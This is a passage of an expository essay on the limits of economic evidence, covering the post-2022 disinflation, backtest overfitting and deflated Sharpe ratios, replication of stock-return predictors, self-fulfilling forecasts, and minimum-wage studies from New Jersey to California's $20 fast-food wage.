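Forty years later, inflation came down without a slump. US consumer prices rose by 9.1% in the year to June 2022. That month the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers said that containing inflation would take five years of unemployment above 5%, or one year at 10%. In December 2022 the median Fed policymaker expected unemployment of 4.6% at the end of 2023. Prices rose by only 3% in the year to June 2023. Unemployment that month was 3.6%, the same as a year before, and it was still below 4% at the end of 2023.

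Inflation had not yet returned to the Fed's 2% target, but unemployment had stayed far below the levels Summers had in mind. At least three explanations fit these facts. Supply chains recovered and energy prices fell, which would have lowered inflation with little help from the Fed. People may also have kept expecting inflation to return to about 2%, so that no recession was needed to lower their expectations. Or the Phillips curve may be steep when workers are scarce, in which case a small drop in demand for labour lowers inflation a lot.

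These explanations are compatible, and economists disagree mainly about how much each one contributed. All the causes operated in the same two years, and nobody observed those years without the Fed's rate rises. Comparing regions adds observations, but all US regions have the same central bank, so the comparison can't show what a different national policy would have done.

Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026) show in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals* how much depends on what people expect. They ask what the Fed could have done from the summer of 2021. This question involves policy over a longer period, but measured shocks mostly reveal the effects of short-lived changes in interest rates. They therefore use structural models to estimate the effects of longer-lasting changes, first making sure that each model reproduces the measured effects.

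In the standard models, the Fed could have reduced current inflation with little or no short-run loss of output by promising future policy that lowered expected inflation. The same promises don't work in a model whose firms give less weight to the distant future when they set prices. Both kinds of model match the available evidence on short-lived rate changes but have opposite implications for policy.

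The gap doesn't affect every question. Caravello and colleagues also asked how the recession of 2008–09 would have gone if interest rates could have fallen below zero, and whether better policy could have steadied the post-war economy. In those cases, the answers based on the measured shocks alone were much the same as those that also used the models.

### A neural network in a simulated economy

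Some economists have asked whether a neural network could learn from data how people respond to a change in policy, without anyone writing down a theory. Gupta and Imas, in *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, tested this with a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. They generated artificial data from a New Keynesian model, a simple version of the DSGE models central banks use, under many settings of its parameters. After training the network, they gave it settings it hadn't seen and compared its predictions for output, inflation and interest rates over 50 periods with the values the New Keynesian model produced.

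The network's predictions were close, though they slightly understated the largest swings. A linear statistical model of the kind Lucas criticised had a squared error about ten times as large. The network was less accurate at predicting the effect of a single shock over time, which is closer to what a policymaker wants to know. It usually got the initial direction right and the size roughly right, but its predicted path swung back and forth, sometimes with the wrong sign.

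The comparison favoured the network, as Gupta and Imas acknowledged after readers objected. The network had received the economy's parameters and the shocks as inputs. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, a reply on the blog Why Macro, points out that economists never have this information, and that it is enough to work out what a standard model will do. The test settings also came from the same range as the training settings. When another economist, Apoorva Lal, tested the network further outside that range, it performed worse.

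Gupta and Imas then ran a second version in which the network received only the economic series. It beat a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy data. The objection in the blog post is that the network had trained on many histories and the filter on only one.

A simulation can include many more inflation regimes than history provides. Suppose a network trains on a thousand artificial economies, some with average inflation of 1%, some with 4% and some with 8%. It can learn that output depends on the gap between inflation and its usual level, and will correctly predict no gain from moving to 6%. A network trained only on an economy with 2% inflation cannot learn this, however large it is. The United States has had perhaps three or four distinct monetary regimes since 1945, and economists disagree about when they began and ended.

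Success in the simulation shows that a flexible network can learn, at least roughly, how behaviour varies with policy when its training data are varied enough. This is close to what Lucas wanted economists to estimate. The result doesn't show that real people behave like those in the simulation. If Gupta and Imas had used a model whose firms discount the distant future, the network would presumably have learned a different response to the same policy, and its test scores might have been just as good.

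Chib and Tan (2025) trained a transformer to forecast seven economic series through 2025, using actual US figures and millions of artificial histories generated from the Smets–Wouters model. According to the blog post that borrows the paper's title, simulations made up 90% of the training data. The network did well on several series and learned that interest rates tend to stay near zero once they get there. But it confidently predicted severe deflation for the period after the pandemic, when inflation actually surged.

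## Stock-market strategies, backtests and forecasts that change their object

Stock markets produce new prices every second, while macroeconomists wait three months for each new growth figure. A trader can learn by evening whether the day's bet made money. Even with so much data and such quick outcomes, researchers still disagree about how many of the published patterns in share prices were ever real. One reason is that computers can search the same price history for thousands of patterns, and some will look good by chance. Another is that traders who learn of a real pattern will act on it, which can make it disappear.

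### Many prices, few independent years

Investors commonly judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = average excess return / volatility

The excess return is what the strategy earns above a safe investment such as a government bill, and volatility is the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that beats bills by 5 percentage points a year, with a volatility of 10 points, has a ratio of 0.5.

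A Sharpe ratio estimated from past returns reflects a good deal of luck. As Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) explain in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio estimated from y years of data is about 1/√y when the true ratio is low. Using daily instead of monthly prices hardly reduces this error. Daily prices help to measure volatility, but an investment's average growth over five years depends only on its value at the start and end.

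With the same requirements as in the forecasting contests (5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting real skill), an investor needs about 6.2/SR² years of data to verify a strategy, where SR is its true Sharpe ratio. That is 25 years for a ratio of 0.5 and six years for a ratio of 1. A firm that makes thousands of small, nearly independent trades a day might reach a ratio of 5, and three months of data would then be enough. Verification can therefore be quick for that kind of trading, but is slow for strategies that hold shares for months.

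### The best of many worthless strategies

Most researchers don't want to wait 25 years, so they run a backtest, which calculates what a strategy would have earned on past prices. They can then change the strategy, test it again and keep the version that does best, but that version may have done well by luck. Bailey and colleagues call this backtest overfitting.

The expected size of that luck is easy to calculate. Suppose a researcher tests N independent strategies that are all worthless, with a true Sharpe ratio of zero. The best one's expected ratio is approximately:

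expected best ≈ (1/√y) × [(1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z(q) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q. For 45 strategies, the two values of Z are 2.01 and 2.40, so the bracket comes to 2.24. Dividing by √5 for five years of data gives almost exactly 1.

| Worthless strategies tried | Years of data | Expected best Sharpe ratio |
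|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.57 |
| 7 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 45 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.73 |

Bailey and colleagues also generated about four years of random daily prices and looked for the best monthly trading rule. They varied the day of the month to enter, how long to hold, how large a loss to accept, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall, which gave 8,800 combinations. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that ignored the search gave a probability of less than 1% that the rule's true ratio was below zero, although the prices contained no pattern. A ratio of 1.27 over four years is about what the formula gives for the best of 100 independent strategies. Most of the 8,800 rules were near copies of each other, so testing them all amounted to far fewer than 8,800 independent trials.

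Choosing the strategy with the best backtest can even lead to losses. If prices tend to drift back to a long-run level, that strategy may have done best because it profited from an unusually large move, and it will then lose money as the move reverses. In simulated series of this kind, the better a strategy did in the backtest, the worse it tended to do afterwards.

### Correcting for the search

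In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014), Bailey and López de Prado propose a correction. Their statistic compares a strategy's ratio with the best ratio that a search through worthless strategies would be expected to produce:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(observed ratio − expected best of N worthless strategies) / standard error]

Φ converts the result into a confidence level. A strategy with an observed ratio of 1.5 over five years of normally distributed monthly returns has a confidence level of 99.9% if the researcher tried no other strategies. The level falls to 86% if the strategy was the best of 45 independent attempts, and to 54% if it was the best of 1,000.

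The correction also allows for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. For example, a fund that sells insurance against market crashes may earn a little every month for years and then lose most of those gains in a week. Until the crash, its Sharpe ratio looks excellent. Rare large losses in the data increase the standard error and so lower the confidence level, but the correction can't allow for a kind of crash that the data don't contain.

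N is hard to know because researchers almost never report how many versions they tried, and they may not have kept count. Bailey and colleagues compare leaving out this number to a fraud in which a manager emails a market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half that prices will rise and half that they will fall. Each month the manager drops the people who got the wrong forecast and divides the rest again. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row and don't know about the other 10,230.

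Holding back part of the data for a final test offers less protection than it seems to. If a researcher tests 20 worthless strategies on the held-back data, about one will pass at the 5% level. Researchers also usually know already what happened over the whole period, for example that technology shares did well.

Testing a strategy on future data avoids both problems. Bailey and colleagues praise the researchers Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results for the following six months. They couldn't have fitted the strategy to prices that didn't exist yet. But the standard error of the Sharpe ratio over six months is about 1.4, so a worthless strategy could easily have looked excellent, and a good one could have lost money.

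### How many published predictors are real?

For decades, academic researchers have searched the same US share prices for factors, which are characteristics, such as a company's size or recent returns, that predict which shares will do better than others. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, surveyed hundreds of papers and factors and concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false.

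Harvey and colleagues recommended that new predictors have a t-statistic above 3, whereas researchers usually accept a value above about 2. The t-statistic is an average return divided by its standard error. Among 1,000 worthless predictors, about 46 would have a t-statistic above 2 or below -2, and about 3 would have one above 3 or below -3.

The stricter rule also rejects more real predictors. A strategy's t-statistic is roughly its Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so a real strategy with a ratio of 0.5 takes 16 years on average to reach a t-statistic of 2 and 36 years to reach 3.

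*Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) defends the published predictors. It starts from an earlier study by Hou, Xue and Zhang, in which only 35% of predictors held up, or 18% after a correction for multiple tests, and then changes the method one step at a time.

| Method | Share of US predictors that hold up |
|---|---|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang's original count | 35% |
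| Longer sample, 15 more predictors, different portfolio construction | 55.6% |
| Leave out predictors that the original studies hadn't found significant | 61.3% |
| Subtract the return explained by exposure to the whole market | 82.4% |
| Add a conventional correction for multiple tests | 75.6% |
| Use a model that estimates all predictors together | 82.4% |

The fourth step matters because shares that swing more than the market should earn more on average, as compensation for the risk. A predictor that picks shares with smaller swings can earn nothing in total and still beat the return that its low risk would justify. Economic theory supports adjusting for risk, but someone who only wants to know whether the predictor makes money might skip this step.

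The last step uses a model that starts by assuming that every predictor earns zero, then adjusts its estimate for each one using the evidence for similar predictors. If ten ways of measuring whether a share is cheap all predict returns, each one becomes more believable. A large search can therefore strengthen individual results, contrary to the usual view. Jensen and colleagues group 153 predictors into 13 themes and find the same overall rate, 82.4%, in data from 93 countries.

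The strength of this support depends on how independent the evidence is. Ten measures of cheapness pick many of the same shares, so a lucky decade for cheap shares will improve the results of all ten. The model is designed to allow for these overlaps, and the foreign data are harder to dismiss because most of the original studies didn't use them. The paper discloses that Kelly and Pedersen also work at AQR, an investment firm that may use similar strategies. They have published their data and code, so critics can check each step.

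More than twice as many predictors hold up in one study as in the other, although both rely heavily on the same US price history. Much of the gap comes from defensible choices about what to count and how to measure it, so analyst flexibility can affect conclusions about a whole field.

### Mass-produced finance papers

In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov (2025) automated both the search for stock-return predictors and the writing of papers about them. They screened more than 30,000 possible predictors built from company accounts and ran the promising ones through a standard set of tests. For each of the 96 that passed, language models wrote three complete papers, 288 in all. Each of the three gave the predictor a different theoretical justification, and some of the 288 papers cited literature that didn't exist. Novy-Marx and Velikov offered the exercise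 partly as a warning.

If all 30,000 predictors had been worthless and independent, about 80 would still have had t-statistics above 3 in absolute value, and the largest would probably have exceeded 4. A threshold designed for hundreds of published predictors is too low for a search this large. The 96 also had to pass other tests, including comparisons with known predictors, so this calculation doesn't show that they are false.

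The theories are weaker evidence than the statistics. Readers used to treat a sensible economic explanation as some protection against chance findings, because a researcher who had one in advance wouldn't need to search so widely. A language model can write an explanation after the result is known, and a different one on request. If it could explain a chance pattern equally well, its explanation is no evidence that the pattern is real.

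Having a human explanation for a stock-return pattern may not make the pattern much more likely to last. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Andrew Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Tom Zimmermann searched about 29,000 accounting ratios without using any theory and kept those with a t-statistic above 2. After the period used to find them, these ratios retained about half of their returns, much like predictors from peer-reviewed papers. This suggests that the theories added little, but also that the patterns were not all luck, since patterns found by luck alone would have had average returns of about zero afterwards.

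### False discoveries and crowded trades

A predictor of stock returns may stop working because it was never real, or because traders found it. If a characteristic identifies shares that are too cheap, traders will buy them until they are no longer cheap. The later returns then make the discovery look like a mistake, even though the researcher was right.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used the delay before publication to separate the two. They collected 97 predictors from 80 studies. For each, they followed a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the worst. They compared the portfolios' returns in the years the original researchers had studied, during the wait for publication (56 months on average), and after publication.

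Any part of a predictor's return that came from luck should disappear as soon as the original sample period ends, whereas most traders learn of the predictor only after publication. McLean and Pontiff found that the average portfolio based on a published predictor earned 0.58% a month in the original period. Its return was 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication. They attribute at most 26 points of the 58% decline to false discovery, because some traders would have read early drafts and acted on them before publication. They attribute at least the other 32 points to trading by people who had learned of the research.

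Other changes they found are hard to explain by luck alone. After publication, trading volume in the affected shares rose by about 19%. Short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply, bet more against shares with poor predicted returns. Published predictors kept higher returns among shares that were costly to trade, where traders would find it hardest to remove a pattern. A predictor's returns began to move with those of other published predictors and stopped moving with those of unpublished ones, as they would if the same funds were trading the published ones together.

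Trading has also become cheaper over the years, which could weaken every pattern, published or not. When McLean and Pontiff removed whatever was common to all the predictors in each month, the decline after publication was still 53%.

It is still uncertain how much of the decline in returns after publication comes from luck and how much from trading. The ratios that Chen and colleagues found by blind search also lost about half their returns, although no journal had announced them. Traders may have found some of these ratios independently, or traded published predictors that resemble them, but publication itself can't explain the whole loss. Jensen and colleagues say that a cautious statistician should expect some decline for any predictor with a strong record. The decline they found was slightly larger than their model predicted, and they say that either trading or data mining could account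 for the excess. They also cite Jacobs and Müller, who found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. That would make sense if traders act mainly where trading is cheap, but it is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that publishing a pattern destroys it.

### Can a public forecast be right?

The decay of a real predictor is a case of reflexivity, in which people change an outcome by acting on a prediction of it. An epidemic warning can likewise change the course of the epidemic when people respond by staying at home. In *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928), Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued that reflexivity made reliable public forecasts of the economy impossible in principle. People would react to the forecast and make it wrong. If the forecaster allowed for their reaction, they would react to the corrected forecast, and so on.

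Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). Let p be the forecast and f(p) the outcome that follows when the forecaster announces p. A public forecast is correct when p = f(p), which makes p a fixed point of f. Suppose forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 100, and f is continuous, so a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. At p = 0 the outcome can't be below the forecast, and at p = 100 it can't be above it. Because f is continuous, the two must be equal at some p from 0 to 100.

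Take a ministry that forecasts the price of a tonne of potatoes. The higher the forecast, the more potatoes farmers plant and the lower the price at harvest:

f(p) = 100 − 0.5p

If the ministry announces 100, the price will be 50. If it announces 50 instead, the price will be 75. To find the forecast that comes true, it solves:

p = 100 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 100 and p ≈ 66.7

Farmers who hear a forecast of 66.7 plant just enough to bring the price to 66.7. The ministry doesn't need to follow Morgenstern's endless chain of reactions, because it can solve directly for the price at which forecast and outcome match.

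But the ministry has to know f, which means knowing how farmers will respond to forecasts it has never made. Price records from years without a public forecast don't contain this information. If the ministry wrongly believes the slope is −0.3, it will announce 76.9 and the price will be 61.5.

The ministry could also learn by trial and error, each year announcing the price that followed its last forecast. Starting from 100, it would announce 50, then 75, then 62.5, then 68.75, halving its distance from the right forecast each time. This works only if farmers keep responding in the same way, but farmers who have watched the forecasts swing may start to ignore them, much as people adjust to a new policy rule. It also fails if farmers respond too strongly. With f(p) = 100 − 1.5p, the right forecast is 40. A ministry that began at 41 would announce 38.5, then 42.25, then 36.6, moving further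 from 40 each year.

There may also be no correct forecast, or several. If 100 people come to a bar when it forecasts 60 guests or fewer, but attendance drops to zero when it forecasts more, no number the bar could announce would be right. With a bank, opposite forecasts can each come true. If a trusted analyst predicts that the bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and bring it down, while a prediction that it will survive keeps them calm.

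If everyone believes a forecast that a share now trading at 100 will be worth 120 tomorrow, buyers will push it to about 120 today. The fixed point, the only public forecast they can't profit from, is roughly today's price plus a normal return. Grunberg and Modigliani's argument allows for an accurate forecast of this kind, but investors would learn nothing from it that they couldn't already infer from the price.

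### Scoring a forecaster who moves the market

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought these ideas into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). If people act on a model's predictions, the data it will face depend on the model itself. Its error should then be measured on the data it brings about:

performative risk of model θ = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

Here D(θ) is the distribution of outcomes once people use model θ. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on those outcomes would leave it unchanged. The potato forecast of 66.7 is stable. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people's response is weak enough, given the shape of the loss function. In the potato example, that means a slope between −1 and 1.

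A stable model may not have the lowest possible error, and a forecast can achieve the lowest error without reflecting knowledge. Suppose an influential analyst can either predict that a healthy company's share price will be about 50, with a typical error of 10, or announce that the company is finished, which starts a panic and sends the price to zero. The second forecast is more accurate, so a contest that scores only accuracy would reward the analyst for causing the collapse.

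Profits aren't a reliable measure of forecasting skill either. A fund that trades small amounts barely moves prices, but as it grows, its trades push prices up when it buys and down when it sells. Its returns may shrink even if its forecasts are as good as before. Researchers could instead score forecasts of company earnings, since earnings depend less directly on what traders believe, but someone who forecasts earnings well may still not know which shares are overpriced.

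A better test would keep some forecasts secret. Suppose a forecaster names 400 small companies whose shares should beat the market over the next year. An independent office tosses a coin for each one, publishes about half the names and seals the rest, and the forecaster agrees not to trade any of them. The returns on the sealed shares test whether the forecaster had useful information, and the difference in returns between the two groups measures the effect of publication. If each share's return relative to the market has a standard deviation of 35 percentage points and the returns are independent, the average for 200 sealed shares has a standard error of about 2.5 points. One year would then be enough to detect an advantage of 6 or 7 points with reasonable confidence, but not an advantage of 2 points.

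Real share prices don't move independently, so the test would be somewhat less precise. The two groups can also affect each other, because traders who read that one small bank is underpriced may buy the others. A good result for the shares with sealed forecasts would apply to a market that hasn't heard those forecasts, but investors who plan to follow them also need to know how the forecasts will perform once thousands of others do the same.

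Forecasts of the whole market are harder to test because there is only one market. The office could toss a coin each week to decide whether to publish. If weekly returns have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, comparing 26 weeks with publication to 26 without would estimate the effect of publication with a standard error of about 0.64 points. Even if publication moved the market by a full point in an average week, the effect could still be hard to distinguish from chance after a year.

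## Minimum wages and what natural experiments can settle

When one state raises its minimum wage and a similar neighbour doesn't, economists can treat the difference as a natural experiment, although the states weren't chosen at random. They have been doing this for more than thirty years and still disagree about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment.

The simplest theory assumes that employers have to compete hard for workers, and it predicts that a higher minimum wage reduces employment because firms buy less labour when labour costs more. An employer with more power over wages may respond differently. Suppose a restaurant has ten workers at $15 an hour and would have to offer $16 to attract an eleventh, whose work would bring in $20. It would have to give the other ten the same raise, so the eleventh would cost 16 + 10 = $26 an hour, and the restaurant doesn't hire. If the law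 sets a minimum of $16, the ten get their raise anyway and the eleventh costs only $16, so the restaurant hires. At a minimum of $21 it would hire nobody and might dismiss people. Economists call this kind of power over wages monopsony. Because of it, we can't tell from theory alone whether a given rise in the minimum wage will reduce employment.

### New Jersey and Pennsylvania

On 1 April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while Pennsylvania's stayed at $4.25. Card and Krueger (1994), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants from four chains, 331 in New Jersey and 79 in eastern Pennsylvania. They phoned the restaurants shortly before the rise and again about eight months later. When 39 restaurants didn't respond the second time, an interviewer visited each one, so the study could count closures as lost jobs. The table gives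 average employment per restaurant, counting each part-time worker as half a full-time worker.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.4 | 21.0 | +0.6 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.3 | 21.2 | −2.1 |

The method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in New Jersey − change in Pennsylvania = 0.6 − (−2.1) = +2.7

Before rounding, the estimate was 2.76 workers per restaurant, a gain of 13%, with a t-statistic of 2.03. Comparing changes in employment removes any lasting difference between the states, such as Pennsylvania's larger restaurants. Subtracting Pennsylvania's change removes whatever affected both states equally, such as the recession at the time.

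The calculation assumes that employment in New Jersey would have changed by the same amount as in Pennsylvania if the law hadn't passed. Most of the estimated gain of 2.7 workers depends on this assumption, because New Jersey's restaurants hardly grew while Pennsylvania's shrank.

Card and Krueger tested the assumption on New Jersey restaurants that already paid at least $5 and so had little reason to react to the law. These lost 2.16 workers on average, almost the same as the 2.28 lost in Pennsylvania restaurants with complete data, which is good evidence that the comparison was fair. They also looked for a false "effect" of low starting pay within Pennsylvania, where no law had changed, and found −0.3. This check was much weaker because the standard error was 22, so it could easily have missed a bias as large as the 14.9 they had estimated by the same method for the two states together.

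The 410 restaurants were also in only two states, so they don't provide 410 independent tests of a law. Suppose fast-food employment in any one state drifts by about 5% over eight months for local reasons, such as a new tax or a closed factory. That is about one worker per restaurant, and the gap between two states would drift by about 1.4 workers. The published t-statistic implies a standard error of 1.36. Combining the two gives √(1.4² + 1.36²) ≈ 2.0, which lowers the t-statistic to an insignificant 1.4. Phoning more restaurants would reduce the sampling error of 1.36 but not the state-level drift.

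Card and Krueger accidentally interviewed 11 restaurants twice, and the two sets of answers suggested that about 30% of the variation in reported employment was error. In *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, David Neumark and William Wascher re-examined the question using payroll records from 230 restaurants in the same chains. They report that changes in employment varied three times as much in Card and Krueger's phone survey as in the payrolls. In the payroll data, employment in New Jersey fell by 4.6% relative to Pennsylvania, reversing the original result.

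In their reply, Card and Krueger (2000) pointed out that Richard Berman, a lobbyist for the restaurant industry, had assembled the first of these payroll records. They used official employment records and concluded that the minimum wage increase probably had no effect on total fast-food employment. Both new estimates were much closer to zero than the original 13% gain, but the two sides still disagreed about whether jobs had been lost.

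### From two states to 138 wage rises

Local accidents can distort a comparison of two states, but using many states and dates helps to average them out. Cengiz, Dube, Lindner and Zipperer (2019) studied 138 rises in US state minimum wages between 1979 and 2016. For each rise, they counted the jobs that disappeared just below the new minimum and those that appeared at or just above it. The two numbers were nearly equal, each about 1.7% of total employment. Employers seemed to have raised workers' pay and kept them on.

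Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, reran this analysis with almost the same data and objected to two choices by Cengiz and colleagues. The first was dividing employment by the state's current population. If a state with 600 jobs and 1,000 people loses 6 jobs and 10 people, the ratio stays at 0.6 and doesn't show the lost jobs. The second was counting only jobs paying from $4 below to $5 above the new minimum.

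With population held fixed, total employment fell by an average of 0.6% over the five years after a minimum wage rise, or by 1.3% if small states counted as much as large ones. The 0.6% fall equals about a third of the drop in jobs paying less than the new minimum. Restaurant employment fell in all 18 versions of the main analysis, by 0.9% to 2.0%.

The new choices are debatable too. Of the 1.3% loss, 0.8 points came from jobs paying over $5 more than the minimum, which a minimum wage should hardly affect directly. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez reply that when a firm closes, its better-paid staff also lose their jobs. But states that raise their minimum wage may also have expensive housing that drives people away, in which case dividing by current population is a sensible way to remove a confounder. The restaurant losses are harder to explain by housing costs, because they appeared even with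 the original population measure.

The 138 rises were also not fully independent, because 58 of them came within five years of an earlier one in the same state. Leaving out those 58 made most of the estimated losses larger.

Experts draw conflicting conclusions from this literature. Dube and Lindner (2024) wrote in a handbook chapter that modern methods "correctly show a null effect", while Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez conclude from the same methods that higher minimum wages reduce employment. According to a critical survey by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, the Berkeley economist Michael Reich told Congress that minimum wages of up to $15 had "no negative employment effects".

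Studies of particular places also conflict. *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations* (Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues, 2023) compared US counties whose minimum wage rose to $15 with weighted combinations of other counties, and found no loss of fast-food jobs. *Minimum Wages and Labor Markets in the Twin Cities* (Karabarbounis, Lise and Nath, 2022) used a related method on Minneapolis and Saint Paul, and found substantial job losses in restaurants, retail and health.

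### California's $20 wage

California provided a larger test on 1 April 2024, when the minimum wage at big fast-food chains rose from $16 to $20. The early studies found little harm. The Shift Project's *Early Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage* (2024) surveyed 3,420 fast-food workers in the state and compared them with retail workers there and with fast-food and retail workers in other Western states. It found no change in hours, scheduling or benefits. But a survey of people with jobs misses those who lost them or were never hired.

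Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, used two official datasets, the QCEW and the QWI, which draw on employers' unemployment insurance reports. After revising the paper in response to criticism from Arindrajit Dube, they now estimate that jobs fell by about 3.5% after two years. Their first version, which the Cato Institute summarized, put the loss at about 18,000 jobs.

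Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California’s $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, used the same official sources. He estimates that the law raised pay by about 7%, and he reports its effect on jobs as an own-wage elasticity:

own-wage elasticity = % change in jobs / % change in pay

The estimated effect of California's law on employment depends heavily on the comparison group. An ordinary difference-in-differences gave an elasticity of −0.19, or a loss of about 1.3% of jobs for a 7% raise. When Dube gave more weight to the members of the comparison group whose employment had moved like California's before the law, the elasticity shrank to −0.04, a loss of 0.3%. Across 32 versions of the estimate, it ranged from −0.29 to +0.26.

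Reich's team at Berkeley used private data instead. *Economists warned California not to raise the minimum wage to $20* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the team took pay data from Glassdoor and Square, menu prices from DoorDash, and staffing data from mobile phone locations. According to Stocktonia (2026), they counted a phone as a worker's if it stayed in a restaurant for over four hours. This measure would miss a cut in someone's shift from eight hours to five but count a cut from five to three as a lost worker. A draft by Pandit, also based on phone locations, found fewer hours and thinner shifts but no large immediate loss of jobs.

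| Study | Employment data | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clemens and colleagues, after one year | QCEW and QWI | −3% and −1.5% of jobs |
| Clemens and colleagues, after two years | QCEW and QWI | about −3.5% of jobs in both |
| Dube, ordinary comparison | QCEW to autumn 2025 | about −1.3% of jobs |
| Dube, reweighted comparison | QCEW to autumn 2025 | about −0.3% of jobs |
| Reich's team, 2026 | Phone locations | No reduction in jobs |
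| Pandit | Phone locations | Fewer hours, no large job loss |

Researchers also disagree about the effect on prices. Reich's team first reported that pay had risen by 18% and the price of a $4 hamburger by about 15 cents, according to KQED. Their 2026 paper put the increases at 11% for pay and six cents, or 1.5%, for the hamburger. *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* instead used official price indices for all restaurant meals. It compared four Californian metropolitan areas with 17 elsewhere and found that prices rose by 3.3% to 3.6%.

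More time may not settle the matter. Reich pointed out to Rogelberg that immigration raids have complicated later data. A study at the University of California, Merced found that private employment in California fell by 3.1% after the raids increased. Comparing California with other states doesn't remove the effect of a shock that hit California harder. The count of jobs is also uncertain at this scale. In March 2025 the state lowered its figure for fast-food jobs in December 2024 by 21,500 (Pepperdine School of Public Policy, 2025), which is more than the 18,000 jobs in dispute. However, the official datasets that Clemens and Dube used are more complete than the monthly estimates behind that figure.

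The disagreement has still narrowed. All sides agree that the law raised pay, and nobody has found a collapse in fast-food employment or a gain like the 13% reported in 1994. Even if 3.5% of jobs disappeared, a 7% raise for the remaining workers would increase the industry's total pay by about 3%, as long as hours per job stayed the same. Dube also found that workers became much less likely to leave their jobs, as the monopsony theory predicts.

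Economists still disagree about whether raising the minimum wage eliminates almost no jobs or several percent of them. They also know little about what happens over ten years, as restaurants close or automate. California's $20 fast-food minimum wage was about 77% of the state's median hourly wage, so findings from older studies of lower minimums may not apply to it.

### The credibility revolution and its critics

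Card and Krueger's study became a model for much of economics. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued in 2010 that empirical economics had gone through a "credibility revolution". Researchers now looked for a randomized or natural experiment and stated what made the comparison fair, where they had once relied on elaborate models with assumptions that few readers could check. Angrist and Pischke thought macroeconomics had lagged behind. Card, Angrist and Guido Imbens shared the 2021 Nobel prize in economics for work in this tradition.

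Christopher Sims replied that economics is not an experimental science. A natural experiment usually changes several things at once, so researchers still need a model to separate their effects. Few of the main questions in macroeconomics even have a usable natural experiment. Angus Deaton objected that even a perfect experiment's average effect doesn't show why a policy worked or for whom, so it may not hold elsewhere. A state considering a $30 minimum wage would have this problem with all the studies above.

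A good design also leaves analysts with many choices. Nick Huntington-Klein and colleagues (2021) had seven economists independently replicate each of two published causal studies. No two had the same sample size, and in one of the studies they disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. The standard deviation of their estimates was three to four times the typical reported standard error.

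Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, found a similar spread when they pooled three projects in which many analysts had tested the same hypotheses on the same data. They calculated how much wider a study's margin of error should be to allow for the analyst's choices:

H = √((sampling variance + variance between analysts) / sampling variance)

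H would be 1 if analysts' choices made no difference. Its median over five hypotheses was 4.08, which means about 94% of the total variance came from the analysts. The values ranged from 1.72 to 12.69. The highest came from the study of football referees and red cards, and it fell to 2.72 without two outliers. Five hypotheses is a very small sample, and most of the evidence comes from psychology. Critics also say that such projects exaggerate the spread by giving analysts vague questions.

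Estimates in the dispute over the 138 wage rises vary by a similar amount. The estimated change in total employment went from −0.1% to −1.3% when Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez fixed the population, included all wages and counted states equally. The difference is about three times the standard error of either estimate.

### Policy that responds to the economy

New Jersey's legislature had passed its wage rise two years earlier, when the state's economy was healthy, so the recession of 1992 didn't cause it. But central banks set interest rates in response to the economy, and Nakamura and Steinsson (2018), in *Identification in Macroeconomics*, point out that the US Federal Reserve employs hundreds of economists to make sure of this. A longer version of their paper (2017) gives the example of 2008, when the Fed cut rates because a severe downturn was coming. Someone who only compared changes in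 rates with changes in output might conclude that cutting rates shrinks the economy.

One way around this is to study policy changes so large that other influences should hardly matter. In 1936 and 1937 the Fed doubled the reserves that banks had to hold, and from May 1937 to May 1938 industrial production fell by 33%. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz considered the episode close to a laboratory experiment. But the government had also ended a bonus for veterans and begun collecting Social Security taxes, and Keynesians had used the same recession as evidence that government spending strongly affects the economy. The Volcker disinflation has similar problems.

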